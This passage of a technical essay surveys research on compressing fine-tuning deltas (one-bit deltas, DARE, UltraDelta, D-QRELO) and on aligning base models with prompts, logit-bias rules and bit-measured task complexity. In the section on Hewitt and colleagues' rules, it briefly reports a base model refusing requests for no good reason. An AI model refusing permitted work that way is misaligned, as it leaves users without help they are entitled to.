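| Phi-4-reasoning | 70.74 | 71.06 | 71.00 |

The differences are all below one point, and in five of six cases the compressed model scored higher than the original. These gains don't necessarily mean that compression improved the model, because three of the five tests belong to the group on which Llama 2's base model outscored its chat version. A compressed model may gain a little on those tests by moving back toward its base. The comparison shows that compression with extra scales does little harm to test scores, but it includes no base model scores and no test of instruction following, so it doesn't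 show how much of the instruction tuning survives.

### Few bits do not mean low rank

A one-bit delta uses very little storage per weight but can still have full rank. In the small example, the signs have rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The second row is −1 times the first, so the rank is 1. If the last sign were −1, neither row would be a multiple of the other and the rank would be 2. Similarly, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of signs can have rank 4,096, and a random one almost certainly does. A full-rank delta can change the layer's output in every direction, although one bit per weight specifies each change coarsely.

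A low-rank delta stores a few directions precisely and leaves out the rest, while a one-bit delta stores every entry coarsely. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, one bit per entry takes 16.8 million bits, exactly as many as a rank-128 delta at 16 bits per number.

At this equal size, the signs did much better than the low-rank versions on Llama 2-7B Chat. Liu and colleagues made the low-rank versions by keeping the strongest terms of the delta's singular value decomposition, then training all the remaining numbers to match the original model's outputs. The training barely improved chat quality and lowered GSM8K scores, and the rank-16 version scored below the untuned base model on GSM8K. Their plot of a delta from Vicuna-7B, another chat model based on Llama 2-7B, suggests that the low-rank versions did worse because the change is spread over too many directions for a few to account for most of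 it.

They also did the reverse, tuning Llama 2-7B with a rank-16 LoRA on UltraChat, a collection of conversations, and storing the resulting delta as signs. TruthfulQA fell only from 46.84 to 46.60, and MT-Bench from 4.93 to 4.87. The signs of a rank-16 matrix need not have rank 16, so a model can tolerate a large change in the rank of its delta. Storing the signs saved no space here. If the LoRA covered every matrix in the layers, its roughly 40 million numbers took up 80 MB, while the signs take up about 0.8 GB.

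At one bit per weight, the file is still large for a model with about 7 billion weights. Liu and colleagues' file for Llama 2-7B is 1.24 GB, compared with 13.48 GB for the full model. Part of the 1.24 GB is the embeddings and output matrix, which they leave uncompressed, but the signs alone take up more than a hundred times as much space as a rank-1 LoRA for a model of this size. The size of such a file is only an upper limit on the information the change requires.

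### Deleting most of the delta at random

A delta can also lose most of its entries. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu et al., 2023) introduced DARE ("drop and rescale"), which sets each entry of the delta to zero with probability p and divides the remaining entries by 1 − p. With p = 0.9, about one entry in ten remains and becomes ten times as large.

The rescaling preserves the layer's expected output. Tuning changes output coordinate i by the sum of Δᵢⱼxⱼ over all inputs j. After dropping, each term has a one in ten chance of being kept and multiplied by ten, so the expected sum is unchanged.

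Any particular random choice will miss this average by some amount. If 4,096 inputs contribute equally to the change in one coordinate, the typical error as a share of that change is √(p / (4,096(1 − p))), which is about 5% at p = 0.9 and 16% at p = 0.99. If the contributions have different signs and mostly cancel, the error can be larger than the change. That dropping works therefore suggests that many contributions reinforce each other, or that later layers can tolerate a lot of noise.

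Yu and colleagues tested chat, mathematics and coding models tuned from the Llama family. They could remove 90% of the delta's entries without a significant loss in performance, and up to 99% in models with 70 billion parameters. Without the rescaling, removing just 30% or 40% noticeably hurt performance.

Most entries in these deltas were within 0.002 of zero. After continued pretraining, the entries could reach about 0.03, and DARE stopped working. Yu and colleagues conclude that SFT mainly unlocks abilities the base model already has. They also report that dropping 10% of the tuned weights, rather than 10% of the delta, ruins the model.

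That second observation is weak support for their conclusion, because deleting a tuned weight also deletes the pretrained weight inside it. The contrast with continued pretraining is more useful, but a larger delta may reflect longer training or a higher learning rate as well as new abilities.

Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *DARE the Extreme*, examined why the method breaks down. They tuned BERT for two narrow tasks and dropped 99% of each delta. On SST-2, the film review test, accuracy fell from 90.25% to 51.00%, about chance. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can recognize grammatical sentences, the score fell from 56.24 to 4.25.

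Part of the problem was the division by 1 − p, which multiplied each surviving entry by 100. This kept the average right but made the random errors very large. A smaller multiplier makes the average less accurate but reduces the random errors. The best values were about 56 for CoLA and 30 for SST-2, and multipliers chosen on validation data restored the scores to 48.96 and 85.64.

Deng and colleagues got even better results by penalizing the size of the delta during fine-tuning. After they removed 99% of the delta's entries, their CoLA model scored 57.24, slightly above the ordinary uncompressed model. So how well a delta compresses depends partly on the training method, not only on what the task requires.

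### Compressing 2023 models by 80 to 133 times

*Breaking the Compression Ceiling* (2025) combines random dropping with rounding in a method called UltraDelta. It rounds each entry of the delta to one of 16 values, which takes 4 bits instead of 16. It then drops 95% of the entries for 7B models, which makes the delta 4 × 20 = 80 times smaller, and 97% for 13B models, which makes it 133 times smaller.

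UltraDelta keeps more entries in layers where the delta varies more. It also groups entries that round to the same value and drops entries from each group separately, which roughly preserves the proportions of large and small changes. Like Deng and colleagues' method, it uses a smaller multiplier than DARE, and it reduces the multiplier further for deltas with a large trace norm (the sum of the singular values).

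The tests covered three models at each size. WizardMath solved GSM8K problems, WizardCoder solved HumanEval problems and Llama 2 Chat answered TruthfulQA. These were the average scores:

| Version | Compression | 7B models | 13B models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tuned models | none | 45.37 | 50.94 |
| UltraDelta | 80× (7B), 133× (13B) | 45.57 | 52.05 |
| One-bit delta | 16× | 41.89 | 48.42 |
| DARE | 80× (7B), 133× (13B) | 27.40 | 32.20 |

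Compressed by a factor of 80, a 7B model's delta takes up about 160 MB, roughly the size of a rank-32 LoRA stored at 16 bits per number. This assumes a random seed can regenerate the positions of the remaining entries, so the file doesn't need to list them.

*Breaking the Compression Ceiling* suggests that the compressed models may have beaten the originals because dropping and rounding reduce overfitting. That is possible, but the gains are small and uneven. The 7B coding model's score rose from 49.4% to 51.8%, or four more problems out of 164, while the 7B mathematics model's score fell from 41.55% to 38.76%.

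The results are even less informative about instruction following. The chat models were tested only on TruthfulQA, which doesn't measure whether a model can meet the requirements of a request. The models all date from 2023, two years before this method, and come from Llama 2 or its coding version, Code Llama.

### More tuning data makes compression harder

*D-QRELO* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that these methods do much worse on newer models. The average absolute value of the delta's entries was 0.002 to 0.004 in the models it tested, but mostly below 0.0008 in the models used to test earlier methods.

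To find out why, they tuned the base model Llama-3.1-8B on different amounts of data from OpenMathInstruct-2, a collection of mathematics problems with solutions, keeping the rest of the set-up the same:

| Training examples | Average absolute change | Average singular value | Entropy of the delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.000492 | 0.0181 | 8.932 |
| 300,000 | 0.001052 | 0.0553 | 9.348 |
| 5 million | 0.001489 | 0.0967 | 9.617 |
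| 14 million | 0.002147 | 0.1266 | 9.839 |

A delta with higher entropy is harder to store compactly. As the amount of data grew, all three quantities rose and the earlier compression methods did progressively worse.

Li and colleagues argue that a larger delta leads to a larger absolute error. Multiplying the earlier example by 4 would also multiply α and every error by 4. The approximation would still keep five sixths of the squared size, so the relative error would not change. But the base weights would stay the same, so the larger errors would disturb the model more.

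The shape of the delta also seems to change. The average singular value grew sevenfold, while the average entry grew a little over fourfold. If training had only scaled up the same delta, both would have grown by the same factor. The larger runs may have spread the change more evenly over many directions, although a greater share of unusually large entries could also contribute.

More data also meant more training steps, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more varied problems from the effect of longer training.

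Li and colleagues' own method, D-QRELO, starts with a one-bit delta and then stores a low-rank approximation of the remaining error. In the small example, both rows of that error are (−0.005, 0.015), so a rank-1 correction restores the original exactly. Real errors aren't this simple, but they are smaller than the original delta. When D-QRELO compresses the delta to one eighth of its full size, the signs take up half of the storage and the correction takes up the other half. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this correction has rank 128.

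The strongest earlier method in their comparison was *Delta-CoMe* (2024), which had reported almost no loss on models based on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral. It splits the delta into singular directions and stores those with larger singular values more precisely. *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (2025) reports that its best version uses 8 bits for the directions with the largest values, then 3 bits and 2 bits for weaker ones.

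### Instruction following survives better than coding

Li and colleagues report IFEval scores for two recent models and their base versions. The table gives scores on several tests, with the performance gap recovered in brackets. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, and OpenMath2 is Llama-3.1-8B tuned on OpenMathInstruct-2. The one-bit deltas are a sixteenth the size of the full delta, and the others are an eighth.

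| Model and test | Base | Tuned | One-bit | Low-rank | Delta-CoMe | D-QRELO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, IFEval | 34.6 | 82.2 | 67.8 (70%) | 75.4 (86%) | 80.5 (96%) | 78.8 (93%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, IFEval | 39.4 | 83.2 | 71.9 (74%) | 76.3 (84%) | 82.5 (98%) | 83.7 (101%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, LiveCodeBench | 10.0 | 30.4 | 10.7 (3%) | 16.1 (30%) | 23.1 (64%) | 24.9 (73%) |
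| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, LiveCodeBench | 16.8 | 40.5 | 14.4 (below base) | 23.0 (26%) | 32.7 (67%) | 35.1 (77%) |
| Qwen3-8B distilled from DeepSeek R1, AIME 2024 | 7.8 | 45.6 | 8.1 (1%) | 21.5 (36%) | 37.8 (80%) | 42.3 (91%) |
| OpenMath2, GSM8K | 5.5 | 88.9 | 39.2 (40%) | 69.8 (77%) | 80.5 (90%) | 84.8 (95%) |

The same one-bit delta that recovered 70% of the gap on IFEval recovered only 3% on programming. D-QRELO recovered the most on average, 94% of the gap, compared with 86% for Delta-CoMe. On IFEval, though, Delta-CoMe scored close to the tuned models and beat D-QRELO on the smaller model.

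One explanation is that tuning needs to change less for instruction following than for programming, as expected under the re-expression reading. But the tests also differ in how easily a little damage ruins an answer. A model can still obey a word limit after choosing a poor word, whereas one wrong line can make a program fail, and long solutions offer many chances for such mistakes.

Li and colleagues found that compression hurt performance more on harder problems, even within mathematics. For a Llama-3.1-8B model distilled from DeepSeek R1, D-QRELO recovered 88% of the gap on MATH but only 54% on AIME. This fits either explanation, because harder problems may require both finer changes to the model and longer solutions.

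The one-bit results probably make BitDelta look worse than it is. Its scores are identical to those Li and colleagues report for plain one-bit rounding, so they apparently didn't tune the scales, which had made a large difference for Llama 2-7B Chat. BitDelta also had half the storage of the other methods. Limited storage can't explain the losses with Delta-CoMe, which had as much storage as D-QRELO and still recovered only about two thirds of the gap on programming.

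Some parts of a delta were also harder to compress than others. Compressing the early layers usually did more harm than compressing later ones. The normalization layers had a negligible share of the parameters, but compressing them caused the largest loss per parameter. This is more evidence that small changes to their gains can have large effects.

The deltas of the 2023 chat models tolerated one-bit storage partly because tuning had moved the weights so little, so one can't assume that every tuned model's delta will. The smallest dataset in Li and colleagues' experiment, with 100,000 examples, produced changes within the range of those earlier models, and Alpaca is about half that size. Li and colleagues say that with little tuning data, simple compression may already work well and their own method may offer no significant advantage. The older results remain relevant to light instruction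 tuning, but a current chat model's delta also reflects a great deal of training in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

### Compressing a large change and training a small one

The compression results show that a delta found by full training can still work when stored coarsely, but not that training could have found an equally good small update from the start. Training has to adjust all the weights at high precision before the delta can be reduced to signs.

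Even if the low-rank version of a delta works badly, a different low-rank update might still work well. Cutting the Llama 2-7B Chat delta to rank 128 lowered its MT-Bench score from 6.56 to 5.68. But when Biderman and colleagues trained LoRA on general instruction data, even their lower ranks matched full fine-tuning on MT-Bench.

Full training doesn't limit the weight difference to a few directions, so useful and incidental changes can spread throughout it. Keeping only the strongest directions preserves the largest changes, which may not be the ones that matter most to the model's answers. LoRA limits the change to a few directions from the start, so training has to fit the useful changes into them.

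Li and colleagues compared the two approaches directly. They trained a rank-512 LoRA on the same data as OpenMath2, with about as many parameters as the compressed deltas had room for:

| Version | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.45 | 2.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 88.93 | 61.2 |
| Full fine-tuning, then a low-rank approximation | 69.82 | 33.8 |
| LoRA from the start | 74.37 | 49.8 |
| Full fine-tuning, then D-QRELO | 84.84 | 57.4 |

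LoRA beat the low-rank approximation by 16 points on MATH, although both store a product of thin matrices. D-QRELO beat LoRA on both tests. Li and colleagues conclude that fully fine-tuning a model and then compressing it well is the better way to get a compact model.

That conclusion may not extend beyond this comparison. Li and colleagues list only one peak learning rate for LoRA, and LoRA's results depend heavily on that choice. The parameter count suggests that their LoRA also left out one of the three feed-forward matrices in each layer. OpenMathInstruct-2 is so large that a LoRA could plausibly run out of capacity. At 2 bits per parameter, their LoRA could store about 2 billion bits, while 14 million solutions of 200 tokens each would contain 2.8 billion tokens.

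Ordinary instruction tuning uses much less data, which makes both approaches easier. Comparing their IFEval scores on such data at equal file sizes would show whether full training still has an advantage.

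## How much information does the change need, whatever form it takes?

Researchers have made base models answer requests without changing any weights, either by placing a page of text before the request or by applying three hand-written rules that adjust the probability of the next token. Neither method has a rank or a trainable parameter, so comparing them with a LoRA update or a compressed delta means measuring each in bits. A few hundred bits and a short script are enough to make a base model answer many requests, if crudely. The best IFEval score in one set of experiments on a 7B base model took about 3 megabytes.

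### Three rules and no training

Hewitt and colleagues wrote rules that give each token w in the vocabulary a score r(w), and combined them with Llama-2-7B's next-token probabilities by multiplication:

p(w) = p_base(w) · e^r(w) / Z

A score of −5 divides a token's probability by 148, and a score of +1 multiplies it by 2.7. Dividing by Z then makes the probabilities add up to one.

The first rule makes the response increasingly likely to end by adding 0.06 to the end marker's score with every token, which multiplies its probability by 20 after 50 tokens and by about 400 after 100. The second rule changes the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts throughout the response. For instance, it lowers the scores of "I" and "should", because the base model used such words to refuse requests for no good reason, and slightly raises those of the symbols for lists and headings. The third rule discourages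 repetition by subtracting 1.5 from the score of any token already used.

Suppose the base model gives "I" a 30% chance of starting an answer and "Kickball" a 5% chance. The second rule cuts the 30% to 0.2%, so the answer is now much more likely to start with "Kickball" than with "I", and the base model continues from there.

| Version of Llama-2-7B | Win rate against an instruction-tuned copy |
|---|---|
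| Base model | 2.4% |
| With all three rules | 24.4% |
| Without the rule for ending | 10.4% |
| Without the rule against repetition | 14.3% |
| Without the 15 fixed changes | 16.3% |

The answers were often coherent but poor. When asked how US states got their names, the model described the country's size and its first European settlers. Hewitt and colleagues had also adjusted the rules by hand, using a separate set of 56 instructions. Even so, the rules contain very little information. Identifying one of Llama-2's 32,000 tokens takes 15 bits, so the list of 15 tokens takes 225 bits. The scores would add perhaps a hundred more, for a total still smaller than the code that applies the rules.

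### A page of text before the request

A good prompt works better than the rules. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) presents one called URIAL, which is 1,011 tokens long. It describes a helpful assistant, then shows three requests with answers in the style of ChatGPT. The answers typically restate the question in a friendly way, give a numbered list and end with a short summary. One request is for ways to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer declines and suggests something constructive.

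OpenAI's models graded the answers to 1,000 requests from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. The table gives the averages:

| Base model | Plain template | URIAL prompt | Tuned version of the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

In Llama-2-7B, nearly a third of the improvement came from safety, which rose from 1.57 to 4.29. Helpfulness rose from 3.05 to 4.22, slightly above the chat version's 4.10. Another set of three examples did just as well with Mistral-7B, so the choice of examples hardly mattered, as the re-expression reading would predict.

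The style of the examples mattered much more. With ordinary examples and no description of the assistant, Llama-2-7B averaged only 3.18, so showing it that answers follow requests was not enough. A judge biased toward ChatGPT's style would score URIAL higher even if the content were no better, although the factuality scores also rose, from 3.56 to 4.16. On coding and mathematics, the prompted models still did much worse than OpenAI's, and Lin and colleagues say such tasks may still require tuning.

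There was reason to expect a prompt to work, because tuned and base models usually choose the same next token. "The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs" measured this by having Llama 2-7B Chat write answers and checking how the base model ranked each token, given the same preceding text. The token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The differences came mostly near the start of an answer and in words such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot".

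In this comparison, the base model continues from a good opening that it might not have found by itself. The comparison also doesn't show that the necessary changes are simple. Hewitt and colleagues point out that a weak chess engine might choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, but finding and correcting the other 5% could be very complicated. They wrote their rules partly to test whether the corrections for instruction following were complicated too.

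### A fixed bias on every token

Hewitt and colleagues' second rule is a logit bias, a fixed amount added to a token's score at every step. In *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) learned a bias for every token in the vocabulary. Their main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens. The model was already instruction-tuned, and the tests covered mathematics and science, so the results don't show whether a learned bias can turn a base model into an instruction follower. They do show that a change that ignores the context can achieve little.

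The method needs no access to the weights. The model writes solutions, a program checks the answers, and each token gets credit when it appears in a correct solution. An appearance counts for more if the model had given the token a low probability at that point, so tokens don't get credit just for being common.

The bias raised accuracy on MATH from 30.3% to 33.1%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose from 22.2% to 28.9%, but the test used only 45 questions, so the gain is three more correct answers. The bias made the model more likely to produce mathematical formatting, digits and phrases that conclude a solution, and less likely to restate the question, drift into a tutorial or produce leftovers from web pages.

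The ideal adjustment usually depends on the text so far. A model should raise the probability of 56 after "7 × 8 =" and of 54 after "6 × 9 =", but a fixed bias can only raise both everywhere. Cohen and colleagues show that a fixed bias can match the best possible adjustment only if that adjustment changes the tokens' scores relative to each other in the same way at every point in every response. They conclude that a fixed bias can't rewrite the reasoning, encode conditional rules or make corrections specific to one prompt.

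They also trained a bias to make solutions shorter. On MATH, it cut Llama's average solution from 941 tokens to 864, while a LoRA update cut it to 466. Strengthening the bias eventually made the model stop too early and lose accuracy.

This limitation matters a lot for instruction following. If a user asks for no commas, the model should avoid them only in that response, but a fixed bias against commas would remove them from every response. A bias could still help a model start answering, as the 15 fixed changes did for Llama-2-7B. But removing those changes did less damage than removing either of the other two rules, which both depend on what the model has written so far.

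### Training data that leaves out the task

When Hewitt and colleagues trained on incomplete data, they updated every weight, so the change was not small in the number of parameters. What they limited was the information about how to follow instructions. Their response-only runs used LIMA, a set of 1,030 carefully chosen instructions and answers. The other runs used instructions from a single domain:

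| Training data | Llama-2-7B win rate | OLMo-7B win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| 1,030 responses without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| 571 poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| 374 requests for Python code | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| 1,000 chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Responses alone show what good answers look like, but not which request each one answers. Some responses begin by restating the question, which might reveal the request, so Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite the 99 responses where it found this restatement. OLMo-7B's win rate barely changed, at 43.3%. The markers for the user's and the assistant's turns were another possible clue, but replacing them with neutral labels lowered Llama-2-7B's win rate only to 41.8%.

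Data from one domain pairs requests with answers, but the answers have the wrong form for most other requests. A model trained on mathematics problems still answered general questions in ordinary prose. It often ended these answers with four hash signs and a whole number, the way the training solutions mark their answers. It used the full style of those solutions only when the request closely resembled a mathematics problem.

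A few hundred Python snippets can't contain the information needed to write a biography, so that ability must come from the base model. The snippets may still supply something all these tasks share, such as the pattern that an answer follows the request and then ends. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that training on chess failed partly because games nearly always open with one of a few moves. A model that has learned to begin every response with such a move will go on to write a chess game.

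### Parameters are not bits

The learned logit bias has 128,000 parameters, about as many as the 131,072 in the vectors that Sinii and colleagues added to the layers of the same Llama model. The vectors raised accuracy on MATH by 18 points, compared with 3 for the bias. The two studies used different training and testing methods, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the number of parameters doesn't determine what a change can do.

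The number of trained parameters doesn't determine the amount of information, because precision matters too. TinyLoRA's 13 parameters took up 208 bits at 16 bits each, and 52 parameters at 4 bits each would take up the same amount.

With unlimited precision, a single number could hold any text. If each letter gets a two-digit code from 01 to 26, the word "yes" becomes 0.250519. A whole book would fit into one number with a few million digits, but that number would take as much space to store as the book. Saying that a change "takes one parameter" therefore means little without also giving the parameter's precision.

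Arithmetic coding is a more efficient way to turn text into a number. It divides the range from 0 to 1 among all possible texts, giving each an interval as wide as its probability under a language model. Suppose the first word has a probability of 1/2, and the second has a probability of 1/4 given the first. The two words together get an interval of width 1/8, and specifying a number in it takes about 3 bits. A text with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so text that the model predicts well takes very little space to store.

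A change can also have billions of parameters but contain much less information than their number suggests. Anyone with the base model, training data, code and random seed can rerun the training and get the same weight delta, at least if the computation is exactly repeatable. So the delta can't contain more information than the data, code and seed together, even if every weight has changed.

### Task complexity

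Vergara-Browne and colleagues use bits to put all these methods on one scale. In their definition, a task T has a range of possible inputs and a rule for scoring the outputs. The complexity of reaching an average score d, given a model with weights θ, is

C(T_d | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least d on T when it can use θ

C(T_d | θ) is the size of the smallest file that would let someone who already has the base model reach the score.

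Without a model, the complexity is C(T_d), which should be enormous for a task such as answering arbitrary requests. The difference between this and the complexity with the model is the information the model contains about the task. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that the same difference could measure how much releasing a model's weights would help someone carry out a dangerous task.

They restate the superficial alignment hypothesis as the claim that, for many useful tasks, C(T_d) is large but C(T_d | θ) is small, even at a fairly high score. They found no principled way to set thresholds for "small" and "high", so they leave them open and plot the best score against the program's length.

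Their programs are Python scripts, with standard software libraries free of charge. They built three main kinds:

- A prompt program contains a prompt compressed by arithmetic coding. The script restores the prompt, places it before each request and runs the model.
- A data program contains compressed training examples. The script restores a batch, trains the model on it and goes on to the next. Its length depends on the examples, even if training changes every weight.
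- An adapter program contains the trained numbers of a LoRA update, usually at 16 bits each. In a variant called Bayesian-LoRA, training also chooses the ranks and the precision. A rank-1 update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes 131,072 bits at 16 bits per number and 32,768 at 4 bits.

Prompts gave the best scores for the shortest programs, training data for medium lengths and adapters for the longest.

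Each result is an upper bound on the information needed. If a program of a million bits reaches 60%, a million bits are enough, but a shorter program might do equally well. No general method can find the true minimum, even in principle. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried combining a small dataset with a few trained numbers and couldn't improve on their curve. They don't know whether the curve is nearly optimal or combining the two was a poor idea. Programs based on RL might be shorter, because the model would generate the responses itself and the program would need to contain only the requests and a way to check the answers.

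The length also does not measure the work of finding the program. A compact adapter may have taken a large dataset and many hours of training to produce.

Most of the length of a very short program is its script. A program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's score for translating English into French from 22.6 to 34.4 BLEU. The shortest programs were mostly prompt programs, whose script takes 3,704 bits. If this was one, the prompt itself took 288 bits, or 36 bytes. The total could be quite different in another programming language.

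### Three megabytes for IFEval

IFEval has no training data, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues made their own. They took 15,000 requests with the same kind of checkable requirements from Tulu 3 and had a 32B Olmo3 reasoning model write ten responses to each. Removing wrong and duplicate responses left 37,000 examples. Because the training requests were built around IFEval's rules, the results are better evidence about meeting such requirements than about answering requests in general.

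The base models came from the end of the first stage of pretraining. For Olmo3-7B, the best program reached 68.5%. With random weights in place of the pretrained ones, the best score was 26.6%, so pretraining added about 42 points.

Reaching the maximum with the pretrained model took about 25 million bits, or 3 megabytes. This is less than a rank-1 LoRA on every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B, which takes 42 million bits at 16 bits per number. It is also about one eight-millionth of the size of the text used in the first stage of pretraining, which was roughly 24 terabytes.

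Turning a base model into an instruction follower still takes far more information than the "few kilobytes" that Vergara-Browne and colleagues highlight in their summary. That figure is accurate for some scores on some tasks. On GSM8K, a program of 4,358 bits (about half a kilobyte) raised Olmo3-32B's accuracy to 72.2%. But on IFEval, a program of 100,000 bits (12.5 kilobytes) left Olmo3-7B far below its maximum score, which took a program about 250 times as large.

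After post-training (the SFT and RL stages that produce the released assistant), programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved Olmo3-7B. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this as post-training greatly reducing the information needed to reach the model's existing abilities. Some reduction was bound to happen, because post-training stores information in the weights that a program then doesn't have to supply. The post-training data also included training data for IFEval, so the model had already been trained on this kind of test.

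In their experiments with SmolLM3, a 3B model, none of the small programs raised the base model's IFEval score above 49.6%, while the post-trained model reached 70.5%. The experiments therefore don't show that a small amount of information could close this 21-point gap. Some of the gap could come from the additional 3.2 trillion tokens SmolLM3 was trained on between the base checkpoint and the start of post-training.

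### Why performance keeps rising with data

The original evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis came from the 2023 study that introduced LIMA, in which a 65B model trained on about 1,000 examples answered requests surprisingly well. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, took the hypothesis to imply that a small number of examples should bring a model to its best performance. They trained base models from the Llama and Mistral families on increasing amounts of data and found that performance P kept rising with the number of examples D:

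P ∝ D^(1/b)

If b were 10, ten times as many examples would always multiply the score by about 1.26. The formula must fail eventually, because no score can exceed 100%. The pattern held for mathematics, coding, questions requiring several steps and IFEval, where the training sets had up to 15,000 examples. IFEval scores rose less regularly than the others.

Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the mistakes of Llama-3 models into formatting and reasoning errors. After training on 100 examples, the models had nearly stopped improving at the required format, but their reasoning errors continued to fall with more data.

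They then compared a version of Llama-3-8B trained on 1,000 LIMA examples with one trained on 1,000 GSM8K problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of GSM8K's test problems, and the GSM8K version solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers using the instructions from the LIMA study, it chose the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K version 0.24% of the time. GPT-4o's choices did agree with accuracy on questions that required several steps.

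This is a serious problem for judging superficiality by chat quality. If tuning only selected a format for abilities the model already had, 100 examples that set the format should also bring accuracy close to its maximum. The result also casts some doubt on URIAL's grades, because they came from a similar judge and depended heavily on the prompt's style.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues report that Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes a similar objection. They reply that the claim must include the target score, because a modest score may take very little information and a very high one may take any amount. On GSM8K, a program of about 150 kilobytes brought Olmo3-32B to 78.4%, and much larger programs did hardly any better.

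The two sides disagree more about what "superficial" should mean than about the results. A score can keep rising with more examples while the total information stays small. Even at 500 bits each, GSM8K's 7,500 training problems would total less than half a megabyte.

But the new definition also leaves out part of the original claim, which was that tuning teaches a model which format to use. A kilobyte could hold a choice of format or several facts the model has never seen, and task complexity counts the two equally. Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no threshold for a short program or a high score, so it is hard to say what result would count against their version of the hypothesis.

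### Shallow changes can be large

Another way to define superficial is by where the change happens. In a 2025 study described by Vergara-Browne and colleagues, Chen and colleagues counted an improvement as superficial if training only the model's output layer could achieve it. Training this layer changes how the model turns its last internal vector into token scores, but not how the earlier layers compute that vector. Training the output layer alone wasn't enough for good performance on GSM8K and other reasoning tasks, so Chen and colleagues concluded that tuning for reasoning is more than superficial.

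This definition is useful because it sets a clear boundary. If a model needs only a better output layer, its earlier layers must already have computed the answer. Failure even with a better output layer suggests that some of the necessary computation was missing, or at least that the model wasn't carrying it out in response to the request.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to limit superficial knowledge to what a linear layer can read. When they trained only the output layer of Olmo3-7B, the resulting programs were neither short nor accurate compared with the others. An output layer is large; Llama-3.1-8B's has 525 million weights, or about a gigabyte at 16 bits each. A prompt is far smaller but can change what happens in every layer.

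The output-layer test can't show how much information a change needs, because a task can fail it and still need only a short prompt. The result supports the narrower conclusion that the change has to affect what the model computes before its last layer. The small gains from a learned logit bias, which is even more restricted than a new output layer, are consistent with this conclusion.

### Whether one bit per weight is too many

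Liu and colleagues took their success in storing a chat model's delta at one bit per weight as a sign that fine-tuning adds little information. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that even one bit per weight is a poor estimate. For SmolLM3, it comes to 3 billion bits, while their largest training set, an expanded version of GSM8K's, compresses to 30 million. (They write that one-bit results "understate" the information added, but this comparison shows an overstatement, by a factor of about 100.)

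The argument is sound for that dataset, because a data program can rebuild the tuned model from the examples. It also applies to their own finding that SmolLM3's score on GSM8K stopped rising only with programs of 50 billion bits, about the size of all its weights. Those weights came from training on the same 30-million-bit dataset, so a program containing the dataset and the right training settings should reach the same score. Their data programs used higher learning rates than full fine-tuning did, which may be why they didn't find such a program.

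The one-bit delta does have a practical advantage, which is that people can use the file just by adding it to the base model. Rebuilding a chat model requires repeating all the training, using training data that many developers don't publish.

The comparison also reverses when the training data is large enough. SmolLM3's post-training used 37.5 billion tokens. At around 1 bit per token, that is about 37 billion bits, 12 times the size of a one-bit delta, so the delta would be the shorter description if it preserved what the model had learned. But Li and colleagues found that plain one-bit deltas of recent models lost nearly all the improvement in coding and more than a quarter of that on IFEval. For a heavily trained model, the size of the data is therefore a very loose upper bound on the information needed, and the size of the one-bit delta is an upper bound only for reaching the delta's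 lower score.

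## Would the same small budget teach a model something it does not know?

Training only 13 parameters can improve a model's performance in mathematics. This is evidence that the update elicited an existing ability only if an equally small update would fail to teach a new one.

The evidence so far suggests that the smallest updates could not teach a model much, but an update of a few thousand numbers can teach a simple skill even to a network with random weights. A low score before training doesn't show that a model lacks an ability, because a model that has the ability but doesn't use it can score just as low. Untuned Llama-3.1-8B gets about 1% on GSM8K, partly because it doesn't put its answers in a box.

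### What a small update has room for

Storage limits answer part of the question without any experiment. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts, such as the capital of a country, a model can store. They arrived at 2 bits per parameter, the figure behind Thinking Machines' estimates. Picking one answer out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, so at that rate a new fact of this kind would use up five parameters:

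| Update | Trained numbers | Capacity at 2 bits each | Room for new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLoRA on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13 | 26 bits | 2 |
| One vector per layer in Llama-3.1-8B | 131,072 | 262,144 bits | about 26,000 |
| Rank-1 LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B | 2,621,440 | 5.2 million bits | about 520,000 |

TinyLoRA's 13 numbers can hold at most 208 bits of useful information, or about 20 facts, so they can't have taught the model English or arithmetic from scratch.

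A rank-1 LoRA has far more capacity. Matching 10,000 foreign words to 10,000 meanings takes about 133,000 bits, a fortieth of what it can hold. Training might not manage to use that capacity, but the update's small size doesn't rule out teaching the model something new. When a rank-1 LoRA succeeds, we need other evidence to conclude that it elicited what the model already knew.

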